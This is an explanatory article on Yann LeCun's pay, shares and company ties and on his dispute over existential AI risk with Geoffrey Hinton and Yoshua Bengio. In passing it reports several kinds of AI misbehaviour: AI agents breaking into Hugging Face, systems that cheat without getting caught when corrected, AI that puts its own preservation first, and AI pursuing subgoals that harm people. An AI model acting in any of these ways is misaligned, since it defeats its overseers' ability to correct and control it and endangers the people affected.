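# Yann LeCun's corporate ties and the AI risk dispute with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

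## The dispute among the three Turing laureates

Computer scientists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layered systems of simple connected units, to find patterns in large amounts of data, and it underlies the AI boom of the 2020s. Journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". They no longer agree about where the technology could lead. Hinton and Bengio warn of existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. LeCun, who worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook, from 2013 to 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, rejects the warning.

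The dispute is partly about AI and partly about the motives of people who make claims about it. Many of them have a stake in what others believe, such as pay, shares, funding or standing that they could gain or lose. A stake creates a conflict of interest when it could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that LeCun had a conflict of interest while Meta paid him therefore does not imply that he was insincere or wrong, and the same holds for anyone on the other side.

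### Shared history

LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton, he and Bengio both worked at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and all three took part in a research programme of the Canadian institute CIFAR, according to GeekWire. When the Association for Computing Machinery announced their Turing Award in March 2019, it credited them with the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a core part of computing (ACM, 2019). Hinton then held a post at Google, LeCun one at Facebook and Bengio a professorship in Montreal. They shared a $1 million prize, partly funded by Google, according to VentureBeat.

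In 2022 Hinton and LeCun were still on the same side of the main public argument about their field, against critics who said that deep learning had hit a wall. They split in 2023, when Hinton left Google in May and told Reuters, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted, that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". Hinton and Bengio disagreed about whether to call for a slowdown. Bengio signed an open letter that spring asking for one in the development of the largest systems, while Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", arguing that China would not stop if the United States did.

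The three seem to have remained friends. In the autumn of 2023, when their dispute was at its worst, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends".

### Where each man stands now

Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with The Guardian, he said he meant the number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to predict it. He compared the risk to a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. His scenario does not require malice, because an AI system working towards a goal that people gave it may "derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", in words quoted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity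 could end* (Ma, 2026).

Bengio's most recent warning appears in the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026). In a blog post that September, he argued that AI systems can already hack and persuade well enough to do people serious harm, and that the danger will grow as they learn to plan further ahead. The Chinese journalist 董 summarised the post in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. Bengio also suspects that AI companies may be selecting for systems that cheat without getting caught when they try to correct bad behaviour.

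LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about extinction. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and called such incidents "totally preventable". He does worry, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, that large companies may shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors.

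Some of this disagreement is technical. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun explained why he disagreed with the other two. He said Hinton thinks large language models (LLMs) are smarter than LeCun thinks they are. LLMs are trained to predict text and form the basis of today's chatbots and most AI agents. LeCun also believes that engineers can hard-wire objectives into a different kind of system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks writing those guardrails would be rather like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others suppose.

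Hinton's remedy is close to LeCun's. In October 2026 he said that humanity would be "toast" unless developers make AI systems that really care about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* reported the remark and added that researchers have no reliable method for doing so. Both men want to build the right aims into the machine, but LeCun expects this to work and Hinton fears it may not. Neither can point to a finished superhuman system as evidence.

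Motives matter so much in this dispute because a listener who cannot check a judgement about AI risk has to decide how far to trust the person who makes it, and an obvious question is what that person stands to gain. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, has complained that Hinton's estimate does not become scientific because a scientist gave it. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) described the figure as an assessment of an uncertain risk, which no scientific test has established. LeCun's "zero concerns" is also an assessment.

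### The exchange of October and November 2023

The public argument began on Facebook in early October 2023, when LeCun called on what he called the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, who did not believe in extinction scenarios or thought people could make AI safe, to speak up. The text survives in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face. Bengio replied. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, Bengio feared misuse and systems that put their own preservation first, and LeCun answered that these threats were imaginary and that open collaboration would keep people in control.

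LeCun's second argument was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported his view that regulating AI research would lead to this "under the guise of AI safety". He thought it would likely harm open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Participants in the dispute usually call these models open source, and Meta's Llama models were the best-known examples. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors to satisfy a demanding rule, but a small developer may have to give up. A rule that makes developers answer for every later use is also hard to meet once strangers have copies of the model.

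In its account of the dispute, VentureBeat reported that Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other academics and experts in late October in proposing, among other things, that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The proposal is some evidence against the idea that their warnings helped the big companies, since those companies have the biggest budgets. But the requirement could still help them if poorer rivals could not afford it.

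The dispute over motives became fully open on 29 October, days before a British government summit on AI safety. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who shares the concern about existential risk, thanked political leaders for seeing that the case for that risk could not be answered with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". He addressed this to LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and it was almost certainly a dig at Meta. Tegmark's list of people who took the risk seriously mixed academics, including Hinton and Bengio, with company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

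In his reply, which DailyAI reproduced in part, LeCun distinguished between the people on that list. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, he wrote, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He argued that if the campaigns succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

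The same post contains the phrase "your fear-mongering campaigns", and reporters disagreed about whom LeCun meant. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) took the target to be the company heads, while The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* took it to be the academics. The second reading fits the wording better, because LeCun was writing to Tegmark and had just grouped him with Hinton and Bengio. So he accused the academics of fear-mongering, which an honest person can do, but he accused only the three executives of seeking an advantage over competitors.

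Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, went further. He told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider reported this as a claim that the companies were lying. Ng did not name anyone, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), but Hinton responded on X on 31 October. He wrote that Ng was describing a conspiracy of big technology companies, and countered that he had left Google so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat".

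Someone who gives up a post at a large AI company to warn about AI is unlikely to be speaking for that company. But this reply leaves Ng's claim largely unanswered, because Ng was talking about companies and the laws they lobby for, and a company can use a warning even if the person giving it wants nothing from the company.

LeCun replied to Hinton, "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping", and described those being helped as people who wanted to lock up AI research and protect their business by banning open models. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun granted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere and not acting out of self-interest. He objected to the effect of their warnings, but warnings that help Google may still be correct.

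In another post from those days, LeCun admitted to having giggled at someone's mock diagnosis of the "AI alarmists", which called Hinton a "world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist". The description is rude, but a naive idealist is nearly the opposite of a person with something to sell. LeCun was also milder than Ng about the executives. He wrote that Hassabis, at least, was sincere. Although he had just praised Meta as a company "not lying" about existential risk, he added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. He thought them wrong, prone to exaggerate, and too sure that they alone could handle the technology. On this account, an executive could believe in the danger and still lobby for rules that happened to suit his company, as often happens with conflicts of interest.

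Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He said governments should start discussing early how to regulate superintelligent AI. He would probably deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so his denial is very weak evidence against it.

Hinton meanwhile attacked the open-source policy that LeCun was defending, sarcastically suggesting that nuclear weapons be open-sourced as well to make them safer. LeCun thought the comparison absurd, because nuclear weapons are designed to destroy cities and AI to amplify human intelligence. On 1 November he said that governments could regulate products, and had to in life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but should leave research and development alone and not set arbitrary limits on computing power. This position narrows the policy dispute considerably, but anyone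 who thinks the danger arises while a company is training a model will still consider rules for finished products too late.

Bengio answered on 2 November. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he told Business Insider, and he called it dangerous to make claims like LeCun's "without any strong evidence that it can't happen". He noted that LeCun himself considered human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades. Hinton similarly objected that LeCun put too much weight on his own opinion. Both objections are to LeCun's confidence and would apply regardless of who paid him.

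LeCun replied that he had made many arguments against the doomsday scenarios, which he called "preposterous", and that he was not relying on his opinion alone because the vast majority of AI scientists and engineers agreed with him. The claim about a majority would need a survey to support it. The first reply is stronger, but LeCun had more to prove than Bengio. Bengio did not claim to know that a catastrophe would come, only that the uncertainty was enough to justify precaution, while LeCun had to be sure enough to dismiss the need for it.

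LeCun and Bengio were closer on the concentration of power than the tone of their dispute suggests. Bengio called it "the number two problem" after existential risk, and he told governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. He too, then, thought governments should consider a speaker's interests when weighing what that person says.

Comments about motives have since become harsher. In 2026 LeCun told Forlini that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", but explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with existential risk. Hinton has suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. He also said in a Guardian interview, reported by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, that he believes Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg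 understand the risks and would rather make money. Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout LeCun's years there.

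## LeCun's posts and money at Meta and AMI Labs, beside Hinton's and Bengio's

LeCun has taught at New York University (NYU) since 2003, and he kept that post during his twelve years at Meta, which hired him in 2013, when it was still called Facebook. Since 2026 his main company post has been chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that raised more than $1 billion in its first funding round. Neither his pay and shares at Meta nor the size of his holding in AMI Labs appears to be public.

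### Career up to 2025

LeCun spent about fifteen years in company laboratories before he became a professor. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) traces his career from 1988, when he joined AT&T's Bell Labs. There he developed convolutional neural networks, a design that let computers recognise images such as handwritten digits. NCR put his digit-reading system into bank machines in the mid-1990s, and at one point it processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. He moved to NYU after a short spell at the NEC Research Institute. He also co-founded a biometric authentication company and a music technology company, according to The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts.

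In 2002 LeCun turned down an offer to become Google's director of research. Nolan reported in Business Insider that his reasons included the company's size and the low salary, since he had teenage sons to support. LeCun acknowledged that the share options "would have ended up stratospheric". The episode is poor evidence that he does not care about money, because he could not have known he was giving up a fortune and he declined partly because the salary was too low.

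Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 as founding director of its AI research laboratory, FAIR. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, writes that he spent five years in that post and seven as chief AI scientist, so he changed roles in about 2018. He also persuaded Facebook to open a FAIR laboratory in 2015 in Paris, where he later based AMI Labs.

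LeCun's position at Meta weakened in 2025. In June the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, but after the reorganisation he reported to Wang. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" while the company favoured teams closer to its products, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. LeCun also disagreed with the company about the promise of LLMs.

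The Financial Times reported in November that LeCun planned to leave Meta. He confirmed it on 18 November and left at the end of the year. The reorganisation clearly reduced his standing there, though nothing public shows whether it cost him any money.

### Pay and shares at Meta

No figure for LeCun's salary, bonuses or shares at Meta seems to be public. American rules require a listed company to publish the pay of only a few of its most senior executives, and LeCun does not seem to have been one of them.

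LeCun probably earned more than nearly all of Meta's other researchers, because he outranked them. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's research scientists earned between $305,000 a year in mid-level posts and $581,000 in senior ones, with a median of around $400,000. Base salaries for research engineers went up to $440,000, and shares and bonuses could double or triple the total.

The largest packages at Meta are a worse guide to LeCun's pay. In 2025 Zuckerberg was hiring researchers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with offers above $100 million, according to eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup*, and some of Meta's longer-serving researchers resented the gap. One offer, to the former Apple executive Ruoming Pang, was reportedly worth $200 million over several years. Meta made these offers to lure people from competitors at the height of a hiring race, so they show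 very little about the terms LeCun had after joining in 2013.

Shares matter more than salary here because a former employee can keep them after leaving. Meta pays its researchers partly in shares, so after twelve years as a senior employee LeCun very probably owned some. He may still gain when Meta does well, or he may have sold everything. Even a salary at the bottom of the published range would have created a conflict of interest while he worked there. Because the figures are missing, it is unclear how large that conflict was and whether any of it remains.

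### AMI Labs

AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a name LeCun had already used for his research programme at Meta and NYU. He said at the VivaTech conference in June 2026 that the company grew out of a project inside FAIR, with support from Zuckerberg and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Observer reported that he decided to leave Meta once its priorities had shifted towards catching up with competitors and he realised he could raise enough money to continue the work elsewhere.

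AMI Labs develops world models, systems trained to predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. A robot with a good world model could predict that pulling a cup from the bottom of a stack would make the stack fall, and avoid doing it. The company's approach builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design LeCun proposed in 2022.

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. LeBrun once headed engineering at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, and later founded Nabla, a French health-technology company. Nabla is AMI Labs' first partner and will get early access to its technology. When LeCun announced LeBrun's appointment in December 2025, LeBrun was to remain Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. The chief operating officer, Laurent Solly, was previously Meta's vice-president for Europe. Meta, LeCun's former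 employer, owns no part of AMI Labs.

In December 2025, before AMI Labs had launched, LeCun was seeking €500 million (then about $586 million) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, the largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding) in European history. Paul and Rooprai, in *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion*, name five investors that led the round together: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the personal investment firm of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

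The other investors included Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* also lists individuals such as former Google head Eric Schmidt, the American investor Mark Cuban and the French telecoms owner Xavier Niel. Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, invested with his wife, Rosemary.

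Nvidia's investment in AMI Labs has an ordinary commercial explanation. Any AI company that grows is likely to need more chips, and Nvidia also put money into World Labs, a competing developer of world models. Huang's criticism of Hinton's estimate might raise the suspicion that Nvidia was paying LeCun to agree with its head, but LeCun had dismissed the risk for years before AMI Labs existed.

Meta did not invest in AMI Labs, but the two companies planned a partnership, which The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* still described as expected in March 2026. That month LeCun told Reuters that he was talking to Meta about using AMI Labs' technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which he called "probably one of the shorter term potential applications". If the talks succeed, Meta will be a customer of the company he chairs, and he will have a reason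 to care about Meta's goodwill even if he no longer owns any Meta shares.

AMI Labs' investors were backing a company that was less than three months old in March and had about a dozen employees in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. LeBrun said that it would start with fundamental research and was not the sort of company that "can release a product in three months" and have revenue in six. Its first intended customers are organisations that run complicated physical systems, such as carmakers, aerospace firms, manufacturers and drug companies. But LeCun told Reuters that he wanted AMI Labs to become "the main provider of intelligent systems", whatever the application.

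AMI Labs's progress since then has been hard to judge from outside. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the French economy ministry added the company to the Next40, its list of the country's 40 most innovative start-ups. The listing shows official favour but is little evidence of sales. In September Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans in public, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article. AMI Labs has looked at uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but it does not seem to have announced a product or a further funding round by early December 2026.

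### What one per cent of AMI Labs is worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of what LeCun could gain. The $3.5 billion is a pre-money valuation, meaning the value that the investors and the company agreed on before the new cash arrived. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) confirms that the figure leaves out the money raised. The cash then belonged to the company, so it has to be added:

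$3.50 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

Each one per cent of AMI Labs was therefore worth about $45 million on paper, more than a hundred years of pay for the median research scientist at Meta. The new investors' $1.03 billion bought about 23 per cent of the $4.53 billion company, which left about 77 per cent for LeCun, the other founders, the employees and any other existing shareholders.

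LeCun's share of that 77 per cent is not publicly known. As a guess, it could plausibly be worth several hundred million dollars on paper, since founders usually own far more than one per cent after a first round and his reputation was surely much of what the investors were paying for.

LeCun also could not easily sell such a holding, because AMI Labs is not listed on a stock exchange and start-ups commonly restrict when founders may sell and to whom. Start-up investors also tend to receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything if someone buys the company cheaply, so the headline valuation can overstate the value of a founder's shares. Later funding rounds could also shrink LeCun's percentage, and the company could fail.

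Paper wealth of this kind sometimes becomes real. In 2026 the chip-maker AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, a company of about 70 employees that the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li had founded two years earlier. AMD is paying entirely in its own shares, according to Boursorama's *AMD rachète la start-up de la pionnière de l'IA Fei-Fei Li*. Because AMD is publicly listed, shareholders can normally sell their shares on the stock market. AMD's head, Lisa Su, said she was buying World Labs for the people Li had brought together. World Labs was further along than AMI Labs, since it already had a platform for generating three-dimensional worlds that people could see working. Still, the deal makes it plausible that LeCun could become very rich from AMI Labs even if the company never sells much.

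This potential gain differs from his stake in Meta. Meta is a huge company whose share price depends mostly on advertising, so no single opinion of LeCun's was likely to move it much. AMI Labs had no established products when it raised money, so its value depends heavily on whether investors believe in his research.

### Funds, advisory posts and other investments

LeCun's financial interests in AI extend beyond AMI Labs. In July 2026 a new venture-capital firm, Extelligence Invest, presented him as one of its two "non-managing" general partners. The firm planned to back young technology companies in Asia, Europe and North America. Within about eight hours LeCun had withdrawn and the firm had scrapped the fund, apparently because of undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. Dina (2026), in *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*, notes that a journalist at Sifted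 had confirmed his involvement with his spokesperson before breaking the story.

Less than four weeks later he joined another firm, 224 Ventures, which had more than $100 million in assets. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm will invest $1 million to $5 million at a time in start-ups valued at under $100 million. The firm is mainly interested in AI applications and in research teams that can build models cheaply, but also in robotics and infrastructure. Partners in such firms usually receive a share of the profits, but LeCun's terms are not public.

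224 Ventures involves much smaller sums than AMI Labs, but it gives LeCun a financial interest in the wider AI industry. Some of the applications it backs may well run on LLMs, so he could profit from the success of a technology he considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

He is also chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a shared AI model from data and computing power contributed by countries, companies and universities. The project belongs to the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that Meta and IBM launched in 2023 to support open-source AI. The post fits his long-held opinions and also connects him to a group his former employer helped set up. It is unclear whether anyone pays him for it.

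LeCun and Hinton share ties to two companies. CuspAI, a British start-up that uses AI to look for new materials, appointed both men to its advisory board in March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded the second company, Discovery Loop, which announced a $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December 2026. One of those colleagues, Oriol Vinyals, is also a partner at 224 Ventures with LeCun. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) names both Hinton and LeCun among more than 200 individual investors. Neither the company's valuation nor the amount either man invested is public.

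Hinton's investment is the more surprising of the two. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work to improve its models and infrastructure. People who worry about existential risk often regard AI that improves AI as one of the most likely ways for humans to lose control. Hinton has therefore put some money into the kind of work that his warnings give people reason to fear. He may think that Dean will do it more carefully than others, or he may simply be supporting a former colleague.

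### The three men side by side

The table shows that the dispute is more complicated than two professors against a man from industry. It covers each man's main posts but leaves out advisory work and personal investments.

| | University post | Company post | Present organisation | Source of its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | New York University, since 2003 | Facebook, later Meta, 2013–2025 | AMI Labs (executive chairman) | Venture funds, companies, a public bank and wealthy individuals |
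| Hinton | University of Toronto | Google, 2013–2023 | None comparable | Not applicable |
| Bengio | Université de Montréal | Co-founder of Element AI, 2016 | LawZero (founder and board member) | Charitable foundations and other donors |

Like LeCun, Hinton combined a university career with a company post. He worked at Google for about a decade, starting in 2013, when it bought a small company he had founded with two of his students. Until May 2023, a critic would have had much the same reason to question either man based on his employment. Their situations diverged when Hinton left Google that month, while LeCun stayed at Meta and later started his own company.

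Bengio has stayed closest to the university, but he also has business ties. He co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI products to businesses until the software firm ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Since June 2025 his main project outside the university has been LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop AI systems without goals of their own. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

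LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no shares that could make Bengio rich the way AMI Labs could make LeCun rich. But it needs donations, and Goldman describes both Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute as funders of work on existential risk. If they stopped believing in that risk, LawZero would probably find it harder to raise money.

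## The case for discounting LeCun's dismissal of risk

When the dispute became public in 2023, LeCun was the only one of the three laureates who dismissed existential risk and the only one who still worked for a large AI company. That overlap proves little on its own, since it would happen by chance a third of the time. What Meta was doing with its models and how closely LeCun's views on regulation matched the company's make the case for discounting his opinion much stronger.

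The claim is only that LeCun's dismissal of risk deserves less trust than the same view from an equally qualified expert who was not paid by an AI company.

### What Meta had to lose

Warnings about extinction were more awkward for Meta than for its main competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to their best models but kept the models on computers they controlled, so their leaders could say that AI might become extremely dangerous and promise to keep it in check. Meta could not take back its open-weight Llama models once others had copied them. If a future model could help someone kill a great many people, an open release by Meta would be much harder to defend than a competitor's sale of access.

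LeCun acknowledged the connection when TIME asked him about critics of Llama's release, one of whom had compared it to making a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store. He replied that open models had been around for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or lethal pathogens that people had predicted, and that society had accepted the printing press even though some people misused it. But he granted that for those who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". His more modest claim that current systems posed no existential risk was enough to defend the models Meta had already released, but defending the release of ever more capable ones required something much closer to a general dismissal.

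One of LeCun's firmest dismissals of AI risk came when Meta had an obvious use for a Turing laureate who held that view. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, describes a press event that Meta held in Paris that June, where LeCun said it was "just preposterous" to think that people would accidentally create a superintelligent system and lose control of it before they noticed. The week before, two American senators had written to Meta questioning whether it had released its first LLaMA model irresponsibly. Meta had meant to give the model only to selected researchers, but it soon leaked online in full.

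In his October 2023 post praising Meta, quoted by VentureBeat, LeCun wrote that at least one big technology company was "open sourcing AI models and not lying about AI existential risk". He was presenting his own opinion about extinction as a point in his employer's favour.

LeCun has conceded part of the case himself. "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent," he told TIME. He added that the job let him see people's motives from the inside, and that these were not the motives outsiders imagined. He ended his answer by rejecting the idea that nobody could be ethical and work at Meta. The interviewer had asked whether being right about neural networks had made him more confident in his controversial opinions, so the admission covers his opinions in general. He did not say that his job had affected his judgement about extinction in particular. The admission was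 candid, but "to some extent" leaves the size of the influence open, and people who know that a job influences their thinking usually cannot tell by how much.

### Licensing of large models

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft supported a framework for new national and international agencies to license the training of very large AI models. According to Kahn, LeCun thought such proposals were a terrible idea and suspected the companies behind them of seeking regulatory capture. Kahn added that it was "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer had joined the open-source camp.

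Meta has a clear interest in opposing licensing, because an agency that licenses the training of a model could also forbid its developer to publish it. However, Kahn did not quote a company statement on licensing. He inferred the match between LeCun's opinion and Meta's position from the company's habit of releasing its models.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, offers the closest comparison because LeCun, Meta, Hinton and Bengio all took public positions on it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of those models.

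Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure that it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include tests of whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm". The bill's main examples were:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
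- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules. It prohibited retaliation against employees who reported dangers.

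Most of this has little to do with whether a superintelligent machine would want to take over. A person could dismiss existential risk completely and still want companies to check whether their models help people build biological weapons. LeCun therefore needed reasons other than his view of extinction risk to oppose the bill.

LeCun's main objection to California's AI safety bill was its effect on open models. Lovely (2024) reports in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that LeCun asked in June whether the bill would mean the end of California's technology industry. He argued that start-ups and academic researchers depended on open-source AI. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote.

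The same month, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of tests for which no standards yet existed. He also argued that the bill would close off one of the main ways small businesses could compete. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that he warned the bill would discourage the release of models such as Llama, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times.

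LeCun and Meta were making nearly the same argument, except that LeCun said Meta itself would be fine. That makes him sound disinterested, and Meta could have afforded the auditors. But few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have hurt most of them only indirectly, by discouraging larger companies from publishing models that start-ups could build on. Meta was the best-known of those companies, so by defending start-ups LeCun was, in practice, also arguing that Meta's releases should be left alone.

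LeCun and Meta did have a real objection to the bill, even if LeCun exaggerated when he predicted that start-ups would die. Wiener amended the bill to make clear that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies of their models outside their control. But developers still had to take reasonable care that copies would not pose an unreasonable risk, including copies from which someone else had removed the safeguards, and that is hard to promise for an open-weight model.

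Hinton and Bengio both supported the bill. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes Hinton as saying that the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks, and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". In September he also endorsed an open letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

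LeCun responded the day after Hinton's endorsement, writing that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, partly because of "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", as VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported. He was therefore willing to believe that working for an AI company distorts a researcher's judgement about AI. He blamed overconfidence rather than money, but a Meta employee could be overconfident in the same way.

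Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so any current employee who signed in support of it was contradicting their employer on a question that mattered to the company. People rarely do that for their own advantage. LeCun agreed with Meta about the bill, so he took no comparable risk by stating his opinion.

### European rules and government advice

A year earlier, in June 2023, LeCun had signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, which criticised the European Parliament's draft of the EU's AI Act for its rules on foundation models (general AI models that companies adapt to many uses). The signatories objected that the draft would regulate these models heavily regardless of their use, and would expose developers to excessive costs and liability. They accepted that developers should have to test new models for safety before release, but wanted the law to state only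 broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts.

LeCun signed as "Chief AI Scientist & Professor" and listed Meta and NYU as his institutions. No other signatory listed Meta as an employer. Yet Reuters' *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023) described the signatories as more than 160 executives from companies "ranging from Renault to Meta". Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. It is unclear whether LeCun had consulted the company, but his signature was enough for Reuters to count Meta among the critics.

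Meta's own campaign in Europe is easier to document from 2024. In August, Zuckerberg and Spotify head Daniel Ek warned that fragmented European rules were holding back open-source AI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech leaders warn Europe risks falling behind due to complex AI regulations*. In September, Zuckerberg and LeCun signed another open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. Bicheno (2024) reports in *Meta, Ericsson, and many others sign open letter to EU* that Meta coordinated this one and ran it as an advertisement in the Financial Times.

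The September letter is the clearest example of LeCun signing on to a company campaign, but it was about data protection, and heise online's *Open letter* notes that it was not directed at the AI Act. The signatories wanted regulators to make quick, consistent decisions that would let companies train AI on Europeans' data. Vice-presidents often sign their company's letters, and this one does not mention extinction. It is good evidence that LeCun sometimes spoke on regulation as a Meta executive, but it does little to explain why he dismissed existential risk.

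In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it went far beyond the AI Act. Two years earlier LeCun had signed a complaint about the same part of the law.

He also advised governments directly. At the Paris event in June 2023, after the White House had left Meta out of a meeting with leading AI companies, LeCun said that Meta was talking to the White House "through other channels" and that he had personally advised the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on AI policy in recent days. That September the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI. France had good reasons to consult one of its most distinguished computer scientists, but Macron was also hearing from an executive of a company his government might regulate. LeCun mentioned the advice while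 defending Meta's standing with governments, so he does not seem to have kept his roles as adviser and executive very separate.
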